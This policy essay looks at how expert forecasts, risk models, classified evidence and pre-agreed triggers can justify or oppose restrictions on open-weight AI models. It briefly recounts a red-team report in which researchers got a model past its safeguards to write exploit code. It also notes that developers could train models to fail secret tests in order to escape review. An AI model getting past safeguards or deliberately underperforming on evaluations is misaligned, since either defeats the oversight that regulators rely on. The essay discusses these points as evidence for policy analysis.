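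A 2023 follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute studied 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking together. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and some of its members attributed their change of mind to outside events rather than the discussion.

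Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried experts gave more weight to theory and to cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out others. Both sides agreed that one of the most useful pieces of evidence would be whether tests found certain dangerous abilities in AI by 2030, but they expected this to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

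Forecasters' records in the tournament gave no guidance on whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. People who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about long-term catastrophes than people who did badly.

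The tournament's results did support combining forecasts. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though no better than extending the existing trend. These results come from ordinary short-term questions, so they do not show that the median is the best way to combine estimates of a rare disaster.

Experts on the newer panel also disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

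In the survey of May and June 2026, the experts' answers depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would improve. The median expert gave a 0.08 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2030 if progress was slow, and a 1 percent chance if it was rapid. The experts also predicted that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress, or $70 billion with rapid progress. Researchers will be able to check the cybercrime forecasts within a few years, which may provide a useful test of the panel. But these questions were about AI in general, so the answers do not show how much harm open weights would add.

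### Risk models that combine estimates with test scores

Asking for the overall chance of a disaster hides the reasons for each answer. SaferAI instead divides a risk into parts and asks experts about each one. For a cyberattack, the basic calculation is:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack five times a year, 2 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 30 percent, the attacks per group by 20 percent, the success rate by 50 percent and the damage per success by 10 percent, the expected harm rises to about $26 million. Several modest increases can produce a large one because they multiply.

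Experts connect these quantities to test scores by considering how a model with a given score could help an attacker. In a pilot study reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed cybersecurity experts five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The easiest of the five had taken the fastest human team seven minutes, and the hardest had taken five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could reliably solve, then estimated the chance that a criminal group using that model would succeed in creating malicious software for an attack on a large company.

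The starting figure, without AI, was 25 percent. The experts estimated that the models of the time would raise it to 30–35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65 percent.

The experts assumed that the criminals could use the model freely, either because they had the weights or because they had got past its safeguards. This makes it possible to estimate the effect of publishing the weights separately. Suppose free use of a model would raise the chance of success from 25 to 35 percent, but only half of the groups could get past the safeguards of a closed version. The average chance would be 30 percent with the closed model and 35 percent with the open one, so publication would add five percentage points rather than ten. SaferAI's pilot did not estimate how many groups could get past the safeguards, though expert elicitation could help with that too.

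*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a similar model of epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. The model covers how many people have the necessary training, how many could make a virus, how many would try, how many would be stopped, and how likely the virus would be to spread. Righetti supposed that AI enabled another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning an attack. He estimated that, without further precautions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1 percent, or about 12,000 additional deaths a year on average.

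Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Their agreement with him is somewhat reassuring, but they had seen his figures before giving their own. His 90 percent range for the higher-risk case is also very wide, from 0.15 to 13 percent, partly because the result depends on how many people would try. Righetti assumed that about 0.3 per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try each year, a number nobody can measure directly.

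### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make such estimates far more cheaply than people. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) found that they nearly match professional forecasters on short-term questions. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticised journalists for exaggerating AI's progress and argued for combining AI with superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had a commercial interest in the answer, but combining the two may still be sensible.

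Success on short-term questions is little evidence that a forecaster, human or AI, can predict rare catastrophes. Forecasters can learn from hundreds of questions that are resolved within months, but a catastrophe that has never happened gives them no such feedback. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. A year without the disaster only slightly favours the first forecaster, and it would take about 330 such years in a row to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1. Researchers could gather similar evidence faster by scoring forecasts of hundreds of different rare events, but they would have to assume that skill at predicting dam failures, for example, carries over to bioterrorism.

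Estimates of AI risk also differ between AI models and human experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates of nine human cybersecurity experts with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the parts of five. The estimates concerned ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The model's estimates of the probability of success at each step were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of how much AI would raise the total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

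Nobody knows which estimate was closer to the truth. The AI's simulated experts agreed with one another more than the real experts did, but they were all the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. The AI was also sometimes inconsistent, predicting that a more capable model would help attackers less. It would be unwise to let a developer meet a burden of proof with AI-generated estimates alone, particularly if the developer's own model produced them.

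### Objections to elicited numbers

The most serious objection to using expert forecasts as evidence is that they lack a track record on rare catastrophes. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. No nuclear or major biological attack followed, but insurgents in Iraq used chlorine bombs, so whether the predicted event occurred depends on how it is defined. Righetti also notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached very different conclusions.

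Supporters of elicitation can reply that officials have to make a judgement anyway. An official who calls a risk "negligible" or "unacceptable" has no better record than a panel, and gives others less to check. A model with separate steps also lets researchers test some of its parts, as they did by comparing forecasts with the laboratory trial. That comparison improves the estimate of what novices can do, but not the estimate of how many people would try.

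The choice of experts can determine the answer. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to its ransomware study, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates, so the people who accepted may have been unusually interested in the danger. The institute chose the worried experts for its 2023 project partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded it. This was reasonable in a study of disagreement, but the 20 percent figure is not a fair measure of what AI experts generally believe. For a decision about open weights, people who favour release and people who favour restriction could each nominate half of the panel. The organisers could publish the two halves' answers separately, because a single average would be misleading if they differed by a factor of 100.

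People also tend to stay close to the first number they see, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. SaferAI told its pilot group that the chance of success without AI was 25 percent. If it had said 10 percent, the experts might have given much lower figures for attacks with AI. Discussion can also anchor people to one another's estimates. The forecasts in the institute's second survey moved closer together after people saw the trial's results and one another's answers, and it is hard to tell how much of that was learning rather than anchoring. It helps to collect estimates privately before any discussion, and organisers could also measure the effect by giving groups different starting figures.

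False precision is a further danger, because a result of 1.5 percent can look like a measurement even when it summarises guesses that differ a hundredfold. Errors also multiply in models with several steps. If each of four factors is 50 percent too high, the result is about five times too high. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They also warn that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme losses, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not how bad the worst attacks could be.

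Experts who don't give a number usually use a word such as "significant", which people can interpret as they like. If experts predict that AI will multiply losses from an attack by ten and losses barely change, people can see that the estimate was wrong. A number published with its range and reasons is therefore easier to correct than a vague warning, as long as people quote the range too.

### What burden the estimates can meet

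Elicited estimates can meet a burden of production. A developer or government that commissions a careful study, includes critics on the panel and publishes the range of estimates has brought forward evidence. In the Benzene case, Justice Stevens allowed regulators to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and a well-run elicitation is a good way to show that support.

Whether the estimates can also meet a burden of persuasion depends on how much the disputed numbers affect the decision. All three ways of combining the five estimates given earlier support restriction at a threshold of 0.05 percent and release at a threshold of 5 percent. At 2 percent, the outcome depends on the method chosen, so neither side has proved its point and the default should apply.

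Expert estimates are most persuasive when they are only part of the case. If a test shows that a particular model greatly helps novices in the laboratory, experts can estimate how that would affect the risk of an epidemic. A government could even agree in advance which combination of test result and estimate would oblige it to act. Such a combination could justify a temporary restriction when the possible harm is very large. Forecasts without such a test would be a poor reason to ban open models in general.

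Estimates are least useful for ruling out a danger. A median of 0.3 percent does not show that a risk is below 0.1 percent, or even below 1 percent, when a quarter of the forecasters think it is 1 percent or more. A developer could not use such a survey to meet a rule-out standard, and a government could not use it to prove a danger by clear and convincing evidence.

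## Classified and hazardous evidence

Experts can judge only the evidence they have seen, and some of the best evidence that an open-weight model is dangerous may be impossible to publish safely. An intelligence agency might know that a terrorist group has downloaded the model, but saying so could expose an informant. A tester might have a transcript in which the model corrects a mistake in a recipe for a virus, but publishing it would give everyone the correction. Either could persuade an official to restrict the model, but the developer and its users would have to trust the official without seeing the evidence.

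A government can meet its burden of persuasion in private, using classified evidence, and still be unable to justify a restriction to the people who must follow it. Developers create the same problem when they claim a model is safe based on tests they won't show anyone.

### Three reasons for withholding evidence

People withhold evidence about AI models to protect state secrets, keep dangerous information from spreading, or protect a company's business. Evidence of a danger is *hazardous evidence* if publishing it would help someone cause the harm.

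| Reason | Example | Who could see it safely | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secrecy | An intercepted message about a planned attack | Judges and reviewers with security clearance | When disclosure no longer endangers a source or method |
| Hazardous content | Instructions a model gave for making a virus | Vetted scientists | When a defence exists, which may be never |
| Commercial confidentiality | A developer's training methods | Regulators and auditors bound to secrecy | When competitors know the method anyway |

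The reasons for withholding evidence can overlap. A list of the biology papers that a developer removed from its training data is a trade secret, and it could also show someone who wants to make a weapon what to read. Officials and companies should still say which reason they are relying on, because each allows different people to check the evidence. For example, commercial secrecy does not justify keeping a test result from a regulator.

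Hazardous evidence can remain hazardous for longer when a model is open. A company can block a dangerous prompt on its hosted model and then publish the details, but the prompt would keep working on downloaded copies of an open model. However, open weights let scientists repeat a secret experiment instead of trusting the report of it, though usually too late to affect the decision to release the weights.

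### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from published material and interviews, without access to secret documents. In *United States v. Progressive*, officials gave Judge Robert Warren secret statements about the article's dangers. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read them. Morland and the editors refused clearances, which would have limited what they could publish, so the lawyers could not discuss the secret evidence with them.

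Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war, so he blocked publication.

The government's case was weakest on the question of what was already public. Its experts maintained that important ideas in the article were not. A researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed weapons report, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of a government library at Los Alamos. Warren kept the ban in place. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained similar information, and the government abandoned the case the next day.

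Officials had a reason for secrecy even about public material, because confirming which published accounts were correct would help a bomb-maker. But outsiders are often better than officials at finding out what is already available, so a government that keeps secret its whole case for restricting a model loses their help in judging the model's marginal risk.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, read both papers in full. In December it recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and the mutations.

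The board could only advise, so the decision lay with the journals' editors, who held the papers back. The plan was to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but no government set up a system to do this. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended largely by flu specialists, favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and heard security information in private. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared in full within three months, Fouchier's after he obtained an export licence from the Dutch government.

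Expert reviewers in this case could see everything, and they still disagreed. They changed their advice partly because the researchers explained the results better. Fouchier's revised paper, for example, made it clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Reviewers of secret evidence about an AI model should therefore be able to question the people who produced the evidence. The case also shows that a system for sharing hazardous details with selected people needs to be working before a dispute begins.

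### Evidence in court

Companies that lose property or business because of secret evidence have some right to answer it in American courts. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and near airspace the Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviewed the purchase, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Officials showed Ralls none of their evidence, classified or unclassified. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The court did not require disclosure of the classified evidence or review the President's judgement about national security.

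The government can sometimes justify a restriction based on future harm without relying on classified evidence. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Members of Congress had received classified briefings, and the government later gave the courts classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law on the public record alone, which covered the data TikTok collected and the Chinese government's power to demand it. Justice Gorsuch welcomed the Court's refusal to consider the classified evidence. The public record supported a prediction about what China might do but did not prove that it had already misused the data.

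A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how a mistake can go uncorrected when a company has no chance to reply. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, based entirely on a four-page memorandum whose main concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during military operations. Anthropic learned of the factual basis only when it sued. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot access its models once the Pentagon has installed them, and could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake.

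Following *Ralls* and later cases, the court ruled in August that the government should have disclosed its unclassified evidence first and allowed a written reply. Secrecy did not justify withholding the evidence, since the government eventually filed the whole record in public. The court also found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, so a vague appeal to national security can hide a bad motive as well as a factual error.

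These rights have limits. The court accepted that the government may act before giving notice in a real emergency, and cited the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money if it learns of a plan to freeze it. A developer that learned of a planned restriction could also publish its weights at once. That risk would justify a short hold without notice, but not withholding the reasons for months afterwards. The court also noted that some foreign organisations have no right to this process, so a Chinese developer with no American presence might never see the evidence against its model.

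### The order of June 2026

The US Commerce Department issued the export order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to disable Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a private "is-informed" letter. It was the first such letter to cover every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends these letters to companies that export chips or chip-making equipment to China and does not publish them.

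The public learned the government's grounds from a news report and a law firm's analysis. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Freifeld (2026) of Reuters, which had seen the letter, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds, a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against diverting goods to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown thought that reports of the models' hacking ability gave some factual support to the second ground, but that nobody had used it before to justify a worldwide requirement.

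Neither ground explains what officials had seen. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of one narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had called officials the night before the order to share a report on getting past those safeguards. Amazon and some officials therefore had the evidence when Lutnick signed the order, but Anthropic had to infer which report had prompted it.

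Anthropic later examined the report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass added almost no marginal risk. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick's announcement referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

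This account comes mostly from the company that lost business. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials had undisclosed intelligence about foreign spies. Still, the danger of helping hackers was a poor reason for silence. Anthropic's summary describes what the model did and compares it with other models without revealing the prompts. The government could have published something similar on 12 June, especially as Anthropic had switched both models off, so nobody could have tried the technique on them.

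The order also affected others who had no part in these discussions, including an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, which sued to overturn it. A developer planning an open release would be in a worse position than Anthropic if it received a similar letter. Because it could not rely on a classifier, it would need to know which ability worried the government before it could try to remove that ability from the model.

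### Secret rules for the federal review

The federal government keeps secret even the rules of its voluntary review of advanced models, which reportedly excludes open ones. The executive order behind the review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is public. It directs officials to create a classified process for measuring hacking ability and makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models the review covers. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

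The threshold for covering a model is also classified, though officials may share it with developers, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The executive order does not classify the framework for how developers take part, but a White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

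Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that on 4 August officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that open-source developers were largely absent from this preview. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described industry fears that companies that were not briefed would not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms.

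Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September it received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October the government withheld 30 further records, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

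The government cited three exemptions for that document, covering classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged government communications such as internal deliberations. The third exemption has nothing to do with danger, and it seems hard to reconcile with the fact that officials showed companies a draft.

The government has good reason to keep the exact test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to fail them and so escape review. But the government could describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to attack a well-defended network unaided, without revealing the questions. A developer would find it even harder to cheat by knowing who reviews the results, how long the reviewers have, and how to appeal.

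### What evaluators and companies leave out

Government testers publish much more than the officials who run the review. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI gave scores with margins of error, described its computers and settings, and explained what each test measured. It kept its 30 malicious hacking questions and its sensitive biology questions private, so readers can see how GLM-5.2 compared with other models but cannot check whether those questions were good. This matters most in biology, where CAISI graded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions could have scored as badly as one that gave working ones.

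CAISI's private programming test contained nothing hazardous, but keeping its questions secret makes the result more reliable because it keeps them out of training data. A test can therefore provide good evidence even if its questions are withheld, as long as someone independent can examine them.

Britain's institute, now the AI Security Institute, once withheld something more important, the names of the models it had tested. In May 2024 it reported that several of five models, identified only by colours, could answer more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates. This was useful evidence about AI in general, but it didn't help anyone decide whether to restrict a particular model. The institute's 2026 reports on open models name the models and give their results on hacking tasks.

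Companies decide what to remove from their reports and have a commercial interest in the choice. California's SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe the kind of information removed and why, so readers at least know that something is missing. Anthropic goes further in some cases under its 2026 safety policy, giving outside reviewers a version of its risk report with few or no redactions. The reviewers can then tell the public whether the missing passages support the company's conclusion.

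How much damage a redaction does depends on what it removes. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to publish needs the result, the baseline, and the number of attempts the testers made, but not the wording of a test question.

### The case for publicity

The philosopher John Rawls gave one reason why secret evidence is troubling even when it is correct. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that everyone should be able to know and accept the principles governing their society. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he added that citizens settling fundamental political questions should rely on reasons that others could reasonably accept, drawing on common knowledge and undisputed science. A developer who has to obey an order based on a secret report cannot assess the reason for the order.

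Rawls was writing about basic principles and constitutional questions, so his argument does not require a government to publish every document behind an export licence. It is more persuasive against secret rules than secret facts, because people can't accept or reject a rule they have never seen. They can, however, accept a rule that lets officials keep facts such as informants' names private.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson developed this distinction in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Some legitimate policies, such as a police investigation that depends on surprise, would fail if the government carried them out in public. But democracy requires citizens to be able to judge what their government does. Thompson argued that a government may keep a policy secret only if the decision to allow such secrecy is open to public debate. For example, citizens can discuss whether the police should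 use unmarked cars without knowing where the cars are.

Under Thompson's condition, a government could act on secret evidence about open models if a public law set out the permitted reasons for secrecy, who checks them, and when the secrecy ends. The federal review only partly meets this condition. The public knows from the executive order that a classified test exists and who is responsible for the threshold, but it has not seen the framework and so cannot debate it.

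Public rules on secrecy are not enough by themselves, because voters may approve a law that keeps hazardous virology secret and never find out that officials are using it to hide a weak test. Someone outside the agency also has to look at the evidence in individual cases.

### Ways to check secret evidence

*Cleared independent reviewers* are experts who can read the secret material and do not work for the agency that produced it. Britain has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer from outside government who sees classified material and publishes reports on how terrorism laws work. A similar panel for AI would need virologists and security researchers as well as lawyers. It would have to be set up before it was needed, because clearance is slow. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing its facilities for top-secret work. The panel's independence would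 be hard to protect because the government grants the clearances and most people with the right skills work for AI companies or depend on public funding.

A *special advocate* is a cleared lawyer who argues for someone excluded from a secret hearing. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate normally cannot discuss it with the person they represent. This restriction would be a serious handicap in a dispute about AI, where the best answer to an allegation may come from an engineer. A lawyer without technical help might not have noticed the Pentagon's mistake about Anthropic's access to its models. Special advocates would need cleared technical advisers and permission to ask the developer general questions that did not reveal the evidence.

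A *summary of the substance* gives the developer itself the main points of the secret evidence. American criminal courts can replace classified documents with a summary if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence as the originals would. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that people under anti-terrorism control orders must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their special advocates effectively, even if the details stay secret. For an AI model, an adequate summary would explain what the model did, how often it succeeded, what help the testers gave it, and whether existing models could do the same. It could leave out the prompts and the dangerous answers. Intelligence reports are harder to summarise, because even a vague reference to a planned attack might reveal who reported it.

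An evaluator can also *attest to a result without revealing the method*. It might certify that a model guided novices through a given share of the steps in making a virus, without naming the steps. This protects hazardous content well, but the certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it. Two evaluators with separate private questions would be more convincing than one, as long as they did not share blind spots. Publishing the result could still help attackers by telling them which open model to download.

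*Disclosure after a delay* works best for software flaws, which usually stop being dangerous once most users have installed a fix. On the day it acts, an agency could publish a digital fingerprint of its evidence, a short code that reveals nothing about the document but lets anyone confirm, once the document is released, that officials haven't changed it. American officials commonly classify information for 10 years or more, which is much too long when an open model may be out of date within a year. For dangerous biology, no delay may be long enough, so later disclosure can't replace an independent review at the start.

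### How much weight secret evidence deserves

A transcript is equally strong evidence whether it is classified or published, so secrecy alone is no reason to discount it. But fewer people have checked classified evidence for mistakes. Outsiders also don't know what an agency left out, because officials can declassify the findings that support their position and keep the rest classified.

*United States v. Reynolds* (1953) shows why someone other than the party withholding secret evidence should examine it. Three civilians had died when a military aircraft crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows sued. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report on grounds of national security, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment.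 A later court found that the government had not committed fraud, but a judge who had read the report in 1953 could have decided whether it needed protection.

A second reviewer can help a great deal. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model is dangerous, which is below the 2 percent threshold for restriction used earlier. An intelligence agency then reports secret evidence that the model is dangerous. Such agencies report danger for 80 percent of dangerous models, but also for 20 percent of safe ones. A cleared reviewer upholds 90 percent of the correct reports and 20 percent of the mistaken ones.

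| What the official knows | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 percent |
| The agency has reported danger | 3.9 percent |
| The reviewer agrees | 15 percent |
| The reviewer disagrees | 0.5 percent |

Without the reviewer, the official would restrict the model. With these figures, the reviewer would reject about three-quarters of the agency's reports, and each rejection would reverse the decision. That holds only if the reviewer's mistakes differ from the agency's. A reviewer who saw only the documents the agency had selected, or who relied on the same informant, would add much less.

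Requiring a second reviewer is therefore better than applying a fixed discount to secret evidence, because a discount would penalise accurate and inaccurate reports alike. When publication is only days away, a government could reasonably impose a short restriction before the review is complete, but it should have to satisfy the reviewer and give the developer a summary to keep the restriction in place. If officials refuse even a cleared reviewer without a good explanation, a court has reason to suspect that the evidence is weak.

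Developers should face the same requirement. A developer that has to show that the risk is low may have good reasons to keep its training methods and its model's most dangerous test answers out of a public report. Those reasons do not apply to a reviewer bound to secrecy, so a developer that shows its evidence to nobody outside the company has not met its burden of production.

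## Evidence thresholds agreed in advance

When Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for more testing, it did not publish what result would make it keep them private, so outsiders had no way to tell whether the tests could have changed its decision. A *trigger* addresses this problem by specifying in advance a finding that obliges someone to act or shifts the burden of proof.

People who disagree about the danger of open models may still be able to agree on what evidence would trigger action. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year thinks the threshold will be met soon, while someone who expects none for decades thinks the agreement will require little more than running the tests.

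### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will delay it until certain safeguards are in place. The main example is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of a hosted model would have to protect the weights against theft and prevent even determined users from getting this help.

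For open models, Karnofsky considers a simpler rule that nobody publish the weights of a model with this ability. He does not endorse it, because open models have especially large benefits. He argues that some dangers might justify stricter safeguards on a closed model but not the loss of an open one.

If-then commitments suit disasters that people can prevent. Karnofsky thinks they are a poor fit for harm that builds up through many small incidents, where it may be better to watch for trouble and respond. They are therefore more useful against engineered pandemics than against ordinary online fraud. Karnofsky helped develop the idea with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

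### The parts of a trigger

A trigger needs five parts:

- The *indicator* is what someone measures, such as the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure.
- The *threshold* is the result that fires the trigger, such as a success rate ten percentage points higher with the model than without it.
- The *measurer* is whoever runs the test and reports the result.
- The *consequence* is what must then happen, such as keeping the weights private.
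- The *deadline* determines when the test must be finished and how long the consequence lasts.

The threshold also has to account for uncertainty. In the trial with 153 novices, people with AI did slightly worse than people without it, so a ten-point trigger based on the best estimate would not have fired. But it would have fired if it were based on the upper end of the confidence interval, which allowed for an increase from 6.6 to about 17 percent. Two sides that had agreed only on "ten points" would still disagree about whether the threshold had been met.

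The best indicator of risk is often impossible to measure. Karnofsky points out that the ideal experiment would ask novices to make and release a real weapon. Researchers can instead use harmless substitutes in a laboratory, or have a human expert stand in for a future AI and advise some participants by text message. If novices did little better with the expert's help than without it, that would cast doubt on the whole threat model.

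Most tests, such as questions about biology, are much cheaper. They are also easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but a model that passes may be safe too. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the trigger is met when a model seems to be getting close to the dangerous ability. A larger buffer misses fewer dangerous models but holds back more harmless ones.

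### The American monitoring scheme

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published the first official scheme of this kind for open-weight models in July 2024. President Biden had asked it to review the risks and benefits of publishing weights. NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there was not enough evidence either to restrict open models then or to rule out restricting them later. A ban would have stopped researchers from gathering some of the missing evidence.

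NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act when the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. Officials would keep a list of possible dangers, including unlikely ones. For each danger, the list would include at least one early indicator, a threshold for it, and possible responses.

NTIA's *Appendix* illustrates this with a model that helps someone in the United States make a weapon. The response depends on how much training the person needs and how easily they can get the materials:

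| Source of materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
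| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

"Models" means restricting certain classes of open and closed models. "Materials" means controlling the ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means placing security controls on the services companies offer for adapting closed models.

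The grid covers defences as well as the model's ability. If a model can help only people with a master's degree or more, strict controls on the materials would remove the reason to restrict it. But the grid has no deadline, and the responsible agency could decide not to recommend any of the listed responses. NTIA offered it to illustrate how officials might reason and left specialists to set the real thresholds.

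It is unclear whether any agency built the full set of indicators and thresholds. NTIA could only recommend the programme, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report. CAISI does some of the work in another form, testing leading open models and comparing them with closed ones. The classified threshold in the federal review reportedly does not cover open models.

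### Three zones for open models

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, sorts models into three zones. Green models can be released without restrictions, yellow models can be released only with restrictions or in stages, and red models cannot be released until they are assessed again.

The framework sets lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones because an open model's developer has to assess the most that a skilled and well-funded person could get out of the weights. A closed model's developer can assess the system customers will use, including its monitoring and refusals.

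The developer judges how much lower the thresholds should be by weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do against society's ability to withstand the harm. This makes sense in principle, because a country that screens DNA orders can tolerate a more capable model than one that doesn't, but published weights reach both at once. A threshold based on the better-protected country would leave the other exposed, while one based on the weakest defences anywhere might allow very few models to be released.

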